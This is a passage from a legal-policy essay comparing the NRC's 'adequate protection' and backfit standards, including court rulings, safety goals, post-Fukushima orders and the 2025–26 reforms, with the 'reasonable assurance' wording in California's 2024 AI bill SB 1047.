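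In the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), decided on 25 July, Mikva and two new colleagues upheld the rule. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, attributes the result to the NRC clearing up the ambiguities of the 1985 version. UCS had challenged the rule as written (a facial challenge), and the judges left it free to bring later challenges to how the NRC applied the rule in particular cases.

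The 1989 panel also treated the 1987 reading of section 182(a) as binding. Williams had called that reading an unnecessary aside, but from then on it governed backfit cases in the D.C. Circuit.

### A hypothetical backfit in both tiers

This example and its figures are invented. A reactor has 20 years left on its licence. Its backup generators are in a building that could flood, and without them the core could overheat and release radioactive material. A release would do $10 billion of harm to the public. Watertight doors would cost the owner $40 million but save $2 million by preventing some unplanned shutdowns, for a net cost of $38 million. Suppose the NRC has decided, without considering cost, that adequate protection requires the yearly chance of a release from flooding to be no more than 1 in 50,000. The real NRC had no general numerical definition of adequate protection in 1988.

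The table follows the same doors under two estimates of the danger.

| | Flooding is a small risk | A new survey finds a larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a release without the doors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance with the doors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm avoided over 20 years | $1.8 million | $19.8 million |
| Net cost to the owner | $38 million | $38 million |
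| Is protection adequate without the doors? | Yes | No |
| Result | The doors fail the cost test | The NRC must order a change |

The expected harm avoided is the fall in the yearly chance, multiplied by 20 years and by $10 billion. In the first column the plant already gives adequate protection, so the doors belong to the upper tier. They would cost about 21 times what they are worth to the public, and the NRC could not justify them unless some benefit missing from the figures made up the difference. In the second column they would still cost nearly twice what they are worth, but that comparison does not matter because the plant no longer gives adequate protection.

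The second column also shows the one role cost may play in the lower tier. The owner could install the doors or move the generators to higher ground for $90 million, and either would bring the risk below 1 in 50,000. Ordinarily the owner may choose between them. If the NRC has to prescribe one method, it may consider cost and choose the doors. It may not choose a $5 million set of pumps that would reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 20,000. The pumps would be the better purchase on a pure cost-benefit calculation, since they would avoid $10 million of expected harm, but they would leave the plant short of adequate protection.

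### Cost and the judgement of what is adequate

The example depends on the figure of 1 in 50,000, and the court's rule is most vulnerable when officials set that figure. They could choose 1 in 5,000 instead because they know that the doors cost $40 million. The plant with the larger flood risk would then give adequate protection, so the doors would move to the upper tier and fail the cost test. The record would contain a technical judgement about floods and a lawful cost-benefit analysis, but it would not show that cost had lowered the level of protection.

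The ban on considering cost could even encourage this. If officials could weigh cost openly, they might set a demanding level and make exceptions for the few plants that could not afford it. Because they are not allowed to, they can avoid imposing an expensive requirement only by deciding that plants are safe enough without it.

UCS thought objective criteria would prevent such manoeuvres. The NRC replied in the Federal Register that a definition in words, such as "not zero risk", would not stop anyone from misusing the term, and that its methods for calculating risk were not yet good enough to support a numerical definition. The agency would instead rely on engineering judgement, case by case, and build up precedents as common-law judges do. It pointed out that UCS had written in earlier comments that the decision comes down to "the reasoned professional judgment of the responsible official".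 The industry had the opposite worry, that the NRC would label every expensive improvement as adequate protection and so avoid the cost test.

In 1987 the court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces the level of adequate protection, which makes the manoeuvre in the example illegal. In 1989 it upheld the rule without the criteria UCS wanted, and left any misuse to be challenged in later cases. The Supreme Court had similarly refused in the Fermi case to assume that the AEC would exceed its powers. This approach is reasonable for a rule that nobody has yet applied, but a later challenger would have to prove that cost had influenced a judgement whose stated reasons were all technical.

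In 1987, UCS told the NRC that cost had blocked improvements to the Mark I containment, a structure meant to hold in radioactive material if the core is damaged. The NRC agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about how the Mark I would perform in such an accident. But its staff had concluded that the overall risk at these plants was not undue, which meant the staff could lawfully consider cost. UCS thought the risk was undue. An outsider who didn't know the staff's reasons could not tell whether cost had influenced their conclusion or whether the two sides simply disagreed about the danger.

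The procedures restrain the NRC more when it demands too much than when it demands too little. When the NRC invokes an exception to the cost test, it has to write down its reasons, and the owner can appeal. The rule requires no such document when the agency decides that a plant already provides adequate protection. Someone who lives nearby can petition the NRC to act, as UCS did in February 1987 over plants designed by the Babcock & Wilcox Company. The NRC's director of reactor regulation denied that petition in October after finding no substantial safety issue.

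## How the NRC has applied the standard since the court rulings

In 1988 the NRC told the Union of Concerned Scientists that it could not yet define adequate protection with a number. It had already published two numbers for the risk from reactors in an August 1986 policy statement on safety goals. The agency uses them to judge whether its rules are strict enough, but it has never made them the legal standard.

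### The 1986 safety goals

Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor. Engineers assumed that severe accidents could happen and designed several layers of protection against them. Officials still proposed numerical limits, which the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes. In 1973 the AEC's staff suggested that each reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a serious accident, such as one that gave people a whole-body radiation dose above 25 rem. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the same frequency for an accident as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, so the two proposals allowed very different amounts of risk.

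In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the committee published a trial set of goals. Each measure of risk had an upper limit that no reactor could exceed and a lower figure to aim for. For every 10 billion kilowatt hours of electricity, the limit was 10 delayed deaths from cancer and the goal was fewer than two. Pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. Even a reactor that met these figures would have needed further improvements if they cost less than $1 million for each cancer death avoided, or $5 million for each early death. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit found a similar two-tier structure in the Atomic Energy Act.

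The 1986 policy kept the idea of goals but set no upper limits. It has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

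One comment on a later rule, as summarised in the NRC's replies (2026), put the resulting figures at 5 in 10 million a year for early death and 2 in a million for cancer. Dividing each by 0.001 gives the ordinary death rates they are based on. The table applies both to an invented town of 10,000 people.

| | Early death in an accident | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
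| Most the plant should add (0.1%) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Deaths a year in the town from other causes | 5 | 20 |
| Average deaths the plant may add | One in 200 years | One in 50 years |

To compare a plant with the first objective, engineers multiply the yearly chance of a large release by the chance that a release would kill a given person nearby. Suppose the yearly chance of a release is 1 in 100,000, and a release would kill 1 in 25 of the people within a mile. Each person's yearly risk is then 1 in 2.5 million, which meets the objective. If a newly discovered earthquake fault doubles the chance of a release, the risk rises to 1 in 1.25 million and the plant no longer meets the objective.

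The objectives measure only some of the harm an accident could cause. One that contaminated farmland for decades but killed few people, because everyone left in time, would barely affect either number. In 1980 the advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and water supplies but proposed no goal for it.

### Why the goals do not define adequate protection

The plant in the example would not automatically lose its licence for missing the objective. According to an NRC memorandum, the commissioners believed when they adopted the goals that existing practice already ensured adequate protection. They wanted a better way to test whether the existing requirements were adequate and whether the agency needed to add any. A plant can therefore miss a goal and still have adequate protection. If the goals defined adequate protection, the NRC would have to order a change for every shortfall, regardless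 of cost.

The other difficulty is that the calculations depend on events so rare that engineers have few or no examples to learn from. The advisory committee warned in 1979 that many decisions would rest mainly on engineering judgement. A legal threshold would give great weight to the difference between 4 and 6 in 10 million, which the methods may be unable to detect. The commissioners have also wanted to keep their discretion. In 1998 they directed that a revised policy should not contain too many quantitative guidelines (NRC, 1999).

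The argument resumed over Part 53, a new set of optional licensing rules for advanced reactors. In 2024 the commissioners rejected a staff draft that would have written the 1986 objectives into the rules. The final version requires applicants to propose their own measure of a plant's overall risk and a target for it, and allows them to use the 1986 objectives.

Commenters objected to this for several reasons. One wanted a number for acceptable risk. Another said that letting applicants choose their own measures could hold similar companies to different standards, and a third suspected the NRC of reintroducing the 1986 objectives indirectly. The NRC replied that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'" Its rules do not define adequate protection, but it still presumes that complying with them is enough to provide it.

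Part 53 does contain some numbers, including a dose of 25 rem that designers must use when they analyse certain accidents. One commenter called this far too high and pointed to international recommendations of 2 to 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC answered that the figure is a design tool and does not mean that 25 rem is acceptable. This is a fair answer, since other rules also limit the risk, but it means that an outsider cannot point to any one number to show that protection is inadequate.

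### New requirements after Fukushima

After the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the NRC issued three orders to American plants in March 2012 and replaced one of them in 2013. The NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* gives the legal basis for each order.

| Order | What it required | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| EA-12-049 (2012) | Equipment and plans to keep fuel cool after an extreme natural event | Adequate protection |
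| EA-12-050 (2012) | Reliable vents to relieve pressure in Mark I and Mark II containments | Adequate protection |
| EA-12-051 (2012) | Instruments that show the water level in pools of spent fuel | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| EA-13-109 (2013) | Vents that also work after the core is damaged | Safety improvement that justifies its cost |

The NRC's judgement of what adequate protection requires can change greatly, as it did with the vents. In 1987 its staff treated improvements to the Mark I containment as subject to the cost test. In 2012 the agency decided that adequate protection required reliable vents at those plants, so it did not apply the test. A year later it did apply the test when it extended the requirement to accidents in which the core had already melted, so the vents fell partly under each tier of the Act.

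The NRC considered the pool instruments a significant safety improvement but not necessary for adequate protection, so it would normally have had to show that they were worth the cost. Instead, it exempted the order requiring them from its backfit rule, as it had done for part of a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes. The staff prepared no regulatory analysis, the usual study of costs and benefits, for any of the three 2012 orders, and noted that urgency can be a reason to skip one.

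Under the cost test, the NRC has also approved requirements whose quantified costs exceeded their quantified benefits. For the 2013 vent order, the gap was $50 million to $77 million at Mark I plants. The NRC justified the order with benefits it had not priced, including better control of hydrogen and an extra layer of defence. A 2009 security rule had estimated costs of $590 million to $857 million and no quantified benefits. The backfit rule allows the NRC to rely on unpriced benefits, but because these can justify almost any improvement, the test restrains the agency less than the industry hoped in the 1980s.

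In 2016 the staff sent the commissioners a draft rule to make the orders on emergency equipment and pool instruments permanent. By then the NRC had asked every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. The draft would have required owners to make sure the new equipment could withstand the recalculated hazards.

On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and leave the recalculated hazards to plant-by-plant review. Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright voted in favor, and Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would be allowed to prepare only for hazards that engineers had estimated decades earlier.

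The disagreement was partly about who has to act when the facts change. The draft would have required each owner to show that its equipment could withstand the newly estimated hazard. Under the final rule, the NRC has to decide that a particular plant needs a change and justify it under the backfit rule. That rule has exceptions for adequate protection, but they help only if the NRC invokes them.

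### The ADVANCE Act and Gilinsky's objection

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed on 9 July 2024, directed the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the agency would license and regulate "in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The Act did not change the wording of section 182(a), but described the agency's safety task as "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

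Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner from 1975 to 1984, calls the longer phrase a "watered-down version" of the standard in section 182 (Gilinsky 2024). He says that the NRC used it for years without legal authority and that Congress has now approved the practice. According to Gilinsky, the NRC defends the extra words as merely explaining that adequate protection does not mean perfect safety. He replies that the agency would never dare to promise only "reasonable assurance of the common defense and security", although section 182 covers security in the same sentence.

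Suppose that adequate protection means a yearly chance of a large release below 1 in 100,000, and that engineers are 90% sure a plant meets it. The NRC might call that reasonable assurance. Gilinsky could answer that a one-in-ten chance of being wrong is too high to support a finding that the plant *will* provide adequate protection. Both would require the same level of protection, but the NRC would accept more doubt about whether the plant meets it. In that sense, Gilinsky is right that the words "reasonable assurance" can weaken the standard.

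His legal claim is harder to defend. Every finding about the future involves some doubt, and section 182 does not specify how much is acceptable. The D.C. Circuit approved the NRC's reading in 1975, and the Atomic Energy Act's section on hearings contained the combined phrase long before 2024. An older NRC letter uses much the same terms to describe the agency's only mission under the 1974 law that created it.

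The NRC's security rules contain a qualifier, so the comparison with security is less damaging to the agency than Gilinsky suggests. The rules require "high assurance" that a plant's activities will not harm the common defence and security, which undercuts his claim that the NRC would not dare to qualify its duty on security. But in 2016 the commissioners told the staff to treat high assurance as equivalent to reasonable assurance when deciding how much regulation is appropriate. That instruction may strengthen his suspicion that the agency treats the degree of confidence as adjustable.

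The Act gave the commissioners a year to tell Congress how they would guide the staff under the new mission. Gilinsky worries more broadly about the staff who review applications, because he expects them to conclude that each hour they spend deprives society of nuclear energy. In a reply posted under his article, Eben Mulder, chief scientist at the reactor developer X-energy, argued that efficient reviews cut redundant work without reducing safety. Neither had much evidence yet about how reviewers would behave.

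### Who interprets the words after Loper Bright

On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to the agency's view.

Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, argue that the ruling has changed the NRC's position on efficiency. The agency first said that "efficient" in the ADVANCE Act meant the same as in its 1991 Principles of Good Regulation. Joslin and colleagues think a court would probably reject that reading and require the NRC to show, through cost-benefit analysis, that the benefits of a rule or licensing decision justify its costs.

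Applying the ADVANCE Act's efficiency goal to every licensing decision would conflict with the 1987 backfit ruling on cost. The ADVANCE Act and the Atomic Energy Act are consistent if efficiency governs only how the NRC conducts its reviews and which improvements it requires beyond adequate protection. The ADVANCE Act supports this reading because it keeps the Atomic Energy Act's safety requirements in force. The 1987 ruling is also fairly secure after *Loper Bright*, because the judges did not defer to the NRC.

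*Loper Bright* probably changes less for "adequate protection" than for "efficient". The Court recognised that Congress sometimes gives an agency room to decide, including through flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". "Adequate" looks like a similar word, and section 182(a) assigns the safety finding to the Commission. One of the Court's examples of delegation was a 1974 provision that lets the NRC define a "substantial safety hazard" by regulation.

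A court would decide whether the law allows the NRC to consider cost, or to accept reasonable assurance in place of a firmer finding. If the agency stays within the limits set by the law, courts should still give considerable respect to its judgement that a particular cooling system is good enough. Gilinsky's objection concerns the statute's meaning, so a court would now decide it independently, but he would have to overcome the older decisions. *Loper Bright* did not reopen past cases merely because judges had deferred to an agency in deciding them.

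### The case that the NRC has been too strict

Reformers make nearly the opposite complaint from Gilinsky's. They accept that reactors must give adequate protection but think the NRC has demanded much more than that. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the licensing rewrite proposed in July 2026 would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The rewrite could save up to $1.86 billion, according to an estimate reported by the American Nuclear Society.

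Joslin and colleagues explain how excess caution can build up. The NRC relies on safety margins and on defence in depth (several independent layers of protection in case one fails). An agency whose only aim is safety may consider each addition sensible, even if the last layer costs far more than the harm it prevents. Joslin and colleagues also point out that the usual methods of estimating risk depend on data from ordinary water-cooled reactors, and that advanced designs have little operating history. Some margins may be unnecessary for a new design, but the NRC has less evidence for identifying them.

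The evidence reformers quote most is how few reactors the country has built. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says that only two became operational in nearly 40 years under the previous process. This does not show that the safety standard was the cause, because cheap natural gas and poor construction management also had an effect. The NRC licensed several reactors that companies never built, and the owners of two at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after construction costs rose sharply. Regulation may still have contributed, since slow reviews and extra requirements can also raise costs.

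Reformers also cite the good safety record of existing plants. Joslin and colleagues caution that this record is partly due to the rules now being revised and to reactor designs that differ from many of the new ones. They are equally critical of the view that a less independent NRC must lead to accidents.

### The 2025 executive order and the new rules

President Trump adopted the reformers' argument in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for how that caution harms the country. The order called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with final rules due within 18 months, by 23 November 2026, but it could not change section 182(a) itself.

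By December 2026 the NRC had finished some of the rules that matter most for reactors, while others were only proposals.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, optional rules for advanced reactors | Final, 30 March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, in effect since 15 May 2026 |
| Reuse of evidence from government demonstration reactors | Final, October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Final, 3 November 2026 |
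| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Published 17 November 2026, due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Microreactors | Proposed; final rule expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |
| Main rewrite of licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule expected February 2027 |

The requirement for Part 53 predates the order. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) traces it to a 2019 law that gave the agency until the end of 2027. The main rewrite has missed the president's deadline. In July 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, expected it to be completed on 29 December, but by September the group's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave the date as 26 February 2027.

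Several of the finished rules change how the NRC becomes confident that a reactor is safe. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls the rule on reusing data from Department of Energy and Department of War reactors the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The NRC says it will still independently evaluate each commercial project's safety. Data from a working prototype could improve the evidence considerably, since the lack of one was a main worry about the Fermi reactor in 1956. The benefit depends on how closely the commercial plant resembles the prototype and whether reviewers examine the differences.

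The hearing rule gives people who want to challenge a licence less time and fewer documents. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three hearing tracks with strict deadlines. The slowest is for new reactors and usually follows an 18-month schedule. The NRC will also no longer have to compile a hearing file of its staff's documents. But it dropped a proposal that would have made challengers argue the merits of their objections before the agency decided whether to hear them. The Maine Yankee decision allows opponents to show that a plant has unusual risks, but they need time and documents to do so.

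The order also directed the NRC to cut its reactor safety advisory committee to the minimum the law requires. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and will no longer automatically review licence renewals. The NRC will withdraw the rule if it receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The change could free experts from routine work, but it could also mean that nobody outside the staff examines an issue that only looks routine, such as the loose plates that blocked the coolant at Fermi.

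The radiation proposal would affect the level of protection more directly. Current rules limit exposure and also require licence holders to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below those limits. The order told the NRC to reconsider this second requirement. *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency proposes to delete the phrase and keep the specific limits. The NRC may remove the extra duty because of its cost if the limits alone give adequate protection, but not if some people depend on the duty for that protection.

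## SB 1047 from February to July 2024: reasonable assurance

Unlike nuclear law, SB 1047 left the first decision about safety to the company planning to build an AI model, and California's attorney general could later challenge that decision in court. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024 with the backing of three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, the last dated 3 September. "Reasonable assurance" was in the bill from the start, but until June it applied to only part of what a developer had to show.

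### Which models and which dangers

The bill was about models that did not yet exist. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or expected to perform as well as one that was. Wiener estimated that the largest models of the time had used about a tenth of that, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version. In June the Legislature dropped the performance test and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million.

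The early versions were concerned with a model's "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable any of the following harms, and if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be criminal for a human
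- other threats of comparable severity

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but wanted the $500 million figure removed. It argued that the amount would be extremely hard for a developer to assess in early testing. A developer might find in testing that a model can break into a power company's network, but the cost of the resulting blackout depends on many things besides the model. The figure made the bill's threshold for harm definite, but it also made it harder to prove that a model stayed below that threshold.

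### Two phrases in the February text

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It was then exempt from most of the bill's duties.

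A developer that could not make the determination had to write a safety and security protocol. The February text already used the later phrase here, requiring the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that, if the developer followed it, the model would have no hazardous capability or the safeguards would prevent critical harms. The same list of requirements required the protocol's tests to be good enough to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The bill did not define "reasonable assurance" or explain what it meant to "reasonably exclude" a possibility.

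The two phrases are not obviously equivalent. If tests leave a developer 98% sure that a model is harmless, harm remains possible, and the developer has to argue that the word "reasonably" lets it ignore the other 2%. "Reasonable assurance" is easier to satisfy on a natural reading because it describes a degree of confidence and does not require the developer to exclude a possibility. Foley & Lardner's *California Proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the early bill, described the test for the determination as a "reasonable belief" that the model lacked the capability, which sounds weaker than either phrase in the bill and suggests how differently lawyers could read the same words.

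The table follows the wording up to the amendments that an Assembly committee proposed in June.

| Version | Test for escaping most duties | What the protocol had to assure | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | No hazardous capability, or safeguards that prevent critical harms | |
| 20 March | Same | Same | Rule on good-faith errors |
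| 16 April | Same, under the name "limited duty exemption" | Same | Developer may skip the decision before training; perjury applies to annual certification |
| 5 June | "Provide reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability | No hazardous capability, or safeguards that prevent unreasonable risk of critical harms | Definition of reasonable assurance |
| June committee amendments | None; exemption abolished | No model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Outside audits from 2028 |

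The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) changed "shall" to "may" in the clause about deciding before training, so a developer that thought its model might be dangerous could go straight to the protocol. It also replaced the name "positive safety determination," which sounds like a declaration that a model is safe, with the more modest "limited duty exemption," which describes only the legal effect.

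### The June changes to confidence and to risk

On 5 June the California Legislature put "reasonable assurance" into both places where the bill had used "reasonably exclude the possibility". It also added a definition, which in full reads:

> "'Reasonable assurance' does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

Another amendment in the same version has received less attention but may have mattered as much. Until June, a developer that relied on safeguards needed reasonable assurance that they would be sufficient to prevent critical harms. The amendment instead required the safeguards to be sufficient to prevent "unreasonable risk" of critical harms. This changed how much risk the developer could leave in place, whereas the definition of reasonable assurance concerned how sure the developer had to be.

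Suppose a model's safeguards leave a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone uses it to cause a mass-casualty attack. Before June, a critic could say that these safeguards did not prevent the harm, since it could still happen. After June, the developer could answer that the risk was reasonable, and then it had to show only that it had good grounds for the estimate. The bill set no numerical limit on reasonable risk, just as the Atomic Energy Act sets none for adequate protection, so it left open whether 1 in 100,000 was reasonable. It also did not settle whether a developer could count the model's benefits or the expense of a further precaution when judging the risk.

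### What a developer had to do under the June text

The duties came in stages, from before training until after release:

1. Before training, the developer could claim the limited duty exemption if it could provide reasonable assurance that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It had to send the state a certification of its reasons under penalty of perjury.
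2. Without the exemption, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and adopt a protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
3. After training, it had to test the model as the protocol described and decide again whether the exemption applied. It had to certify the answer, its methods and its results under penalty of perjury, no more than 30 days after release.
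4. Before releasing a model that was not exempt, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone could use it to cause a critical harm.
5. After release, it had to review the protocol every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

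The certifications would go to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. The Division could publish guidance and advise the attorney general about violations, but it could not approve or refuse a model. A developer with a poor protocol would be breaking the law, but the state would not have to respond before the model's release.

A developer also had an easier way to qualify for the exemption. It could claim the exemption if its planned model would be no more capable than a smaller one that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than a model that was already exempt. This comparison relied partly on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) that were relevant under the definition of a covered model. The June amendments removed benchmarks from that definition but kept the comparison's reference to them, so it was unclear which benchmarks counted.

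### The safety margin and later modifications

A developer could not rely on a model behaving well as first trained, because other people might fine-tune it (train it further on new data), connect it to software tools or remove its safeguards. The June text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. The protocol had to explain how the tests would allow for such changes, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests.

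A hypothetical developer decides that a model would be hazardous if it could correctly plan eight of the ten difficult steps in making a dangerous virus. In ordinary use the model plans three, but after outside experts fine-tune it on biology papers, it plans seven. That is too close to eight for the model to qualify for the exemption. If the fine-tuned model had planned only four, the developer would have a good argument that it qualified. The bill required a "reasonable margin for safety" but didn't specify how wide it should be, so developers could have disagreed about whether a score of six was low enough.

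Failure to qualify for the exemption did not stop the project. Section 22603(b)(4)(A), the clause on the protocol, offered two routes. The developer needed reasonable assurance that following the protocol would have one of these results:

- It would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or enable anyone to produce a derivative model that had one.
- The protocol's safeguards would be sufficient to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harms from a hazardous capability.

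The second route resembles reactor safety more closely. A reactor core is always dangerous, and its owner relies on cooling systems and containment to protect the public. Similarly, the developer in the example could train its model to plan all ten steps and still comply if it had good reason to think that filters would block dangerous requests, that only vetted biologists could turn the filters off, and that nobody could steal the model.

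That route would have been much harder for a developer that wanted to publish its model for anyone to download. Once people have their own copies, they can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Such a developer would mostly have had to rely on the first route and show that neither its model nor a modified version had the capability.

### Good-faith errors and perjury

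Under the rule on good-faith errors, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption before training would still count as having complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the full set of duties.

The protection covered only mistakes about the exemption, so a developer that wrote a mistaken protocol could not use it. The time limit was also short for a technology whose capabilities are often discovered slowly. If a university team found a hazardous capability six months after training ended, the developer could no longer make the report on time and would have to argue that its claim to the exemption had been reasonable.

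The June text defined such a claim as unreasonable only if the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, or a weakness in its testing, that led to the wrong answer. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government standards body, or a testing organisation cited by such a body had identified it by the time of release. This gave developers a more definite test than reasonableness alone. But the other developer did not have to have published its discovery, so on a literal reading, a company could be at fault for missing a risk recorded only in a rival's private test results.

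The bill's perjury provision caused more alarm. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied, correctly, that honest mistakes are not perjury. California's Penal Code defines perjury as wilfully stating as true a material matter that one knows to be false, so an executive who believed in a test that turned out to be inadequate would not have committed it.

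The worry had some basis, though. The Code also treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, and nobody can know for certain that a model has no hazardous capability. An officer who flatly certified this would be taking a legal risk. The risk would be much less if the officer certified that the company had run certain tests, with certain results, and had concluded from them that the exemption applied. The bill required this second kind of statement, because the certification had to give the basis for the decision. A cautious lawyer might still have advised executives not to sign.

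For a first violation, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that meant at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A court could order a developer to stop using or delete a model only if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat to public safety.

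### Whether anyone can prove a model safe

Critics of the bill, including researchers at Caltech, objected that it would require developers to prove that their models were safe. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer has to train a model before testing it, but under the bill could not train the model until it had determined that the model was safe.

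This was a misreading of the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in April that developers only had to determine *whether* they could make the determination. A developer could answer no, adopt a protocol and start training, and the committee expected most developers to do so. The amendment of 16 April made this clearer by letting developers skip that question. The Chamber still repeated the argument in June, using the exemption's new name.

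The objection is stronger when applied to the protocol, which every non-exempt developer needed. The protocol had to be in place before training and provide reasonable assurance about a model that did not yet exist. The AEC dealt with a similar difficulty with the Fermi reactor by requiring less confidence before construction than before operation. SB 1047 also had two stages, but it used the same phrase for both and did not indicate that the standard should rise between them.

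Tests done after training can reveal a capability more easily than they can rule one out. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get a model to produce a working cyberattack and fail every time. If the attempts are a fair sample of what attackers would try, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) But attackers may invent a method that no tester thought of, and the calculation doesn't account for that.

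The June definition answers part of this. It excluded full certainty and practical certainty, so a developer did not have to eliminate the last 3 in 1,000 or refute every theory about what a model might do. After 5 June, nobody could fairly say that the bill required the kind of proof expected in mathematics or a criminal trial.

The definition was much less helpful to a developer that wanted to know how much assurance would be enough. It did not require certainty, but it set no minimum. A developer that was 95% sure of its model and one that was 60% sure both fell short of certainty, and the definition gave no reason to accept the first and reject the second. It also did not address unknown methods of attack, for which nobody knows what percentage to assign.

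Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained more broadly to the Senate committee that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harms caused by strangers who modified their models. This exaggerated the range of harms, since the bill was limited to catastrophes, but the point about strangers was serious. The group also claimed that such threats were imaginary, and the committee responded by quoting prominent AI researchers and executives who had publicly warned of extinction. Those warnings are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not show that a company could measure it.

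The best support for the critics came from a committee that favoured the bill. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, examined a proposal to keep the original developer responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power in the threshold for a covered model. The analysis cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had indicated that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that training data. The developer would have to answer for every modification between that amount and the proposed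 threshold, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

### The committee's amendments and the July text

The committee agreed with the Chamber of Commerce that it was confusing to assess a model before it existed. Its amendments therefore abolished the limited duty exemption, which the Chamber cannot have wanted, since every developer of a covered model would then need a protocol and a risk assessment. The committee reasoned that if very large models are risky enough to regulate, it makes little sense to excuse some of them completely.

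The rule on good-faith errors disappeared with the exemption it belonged to, but the certifications under penalty of perjury stayed. The general law of perjury still protected developers because it requires a knowing falsehood. The signing officer now also had to describe how he or she had checked compliance, including the documents reviewed and any outsiders relied on.

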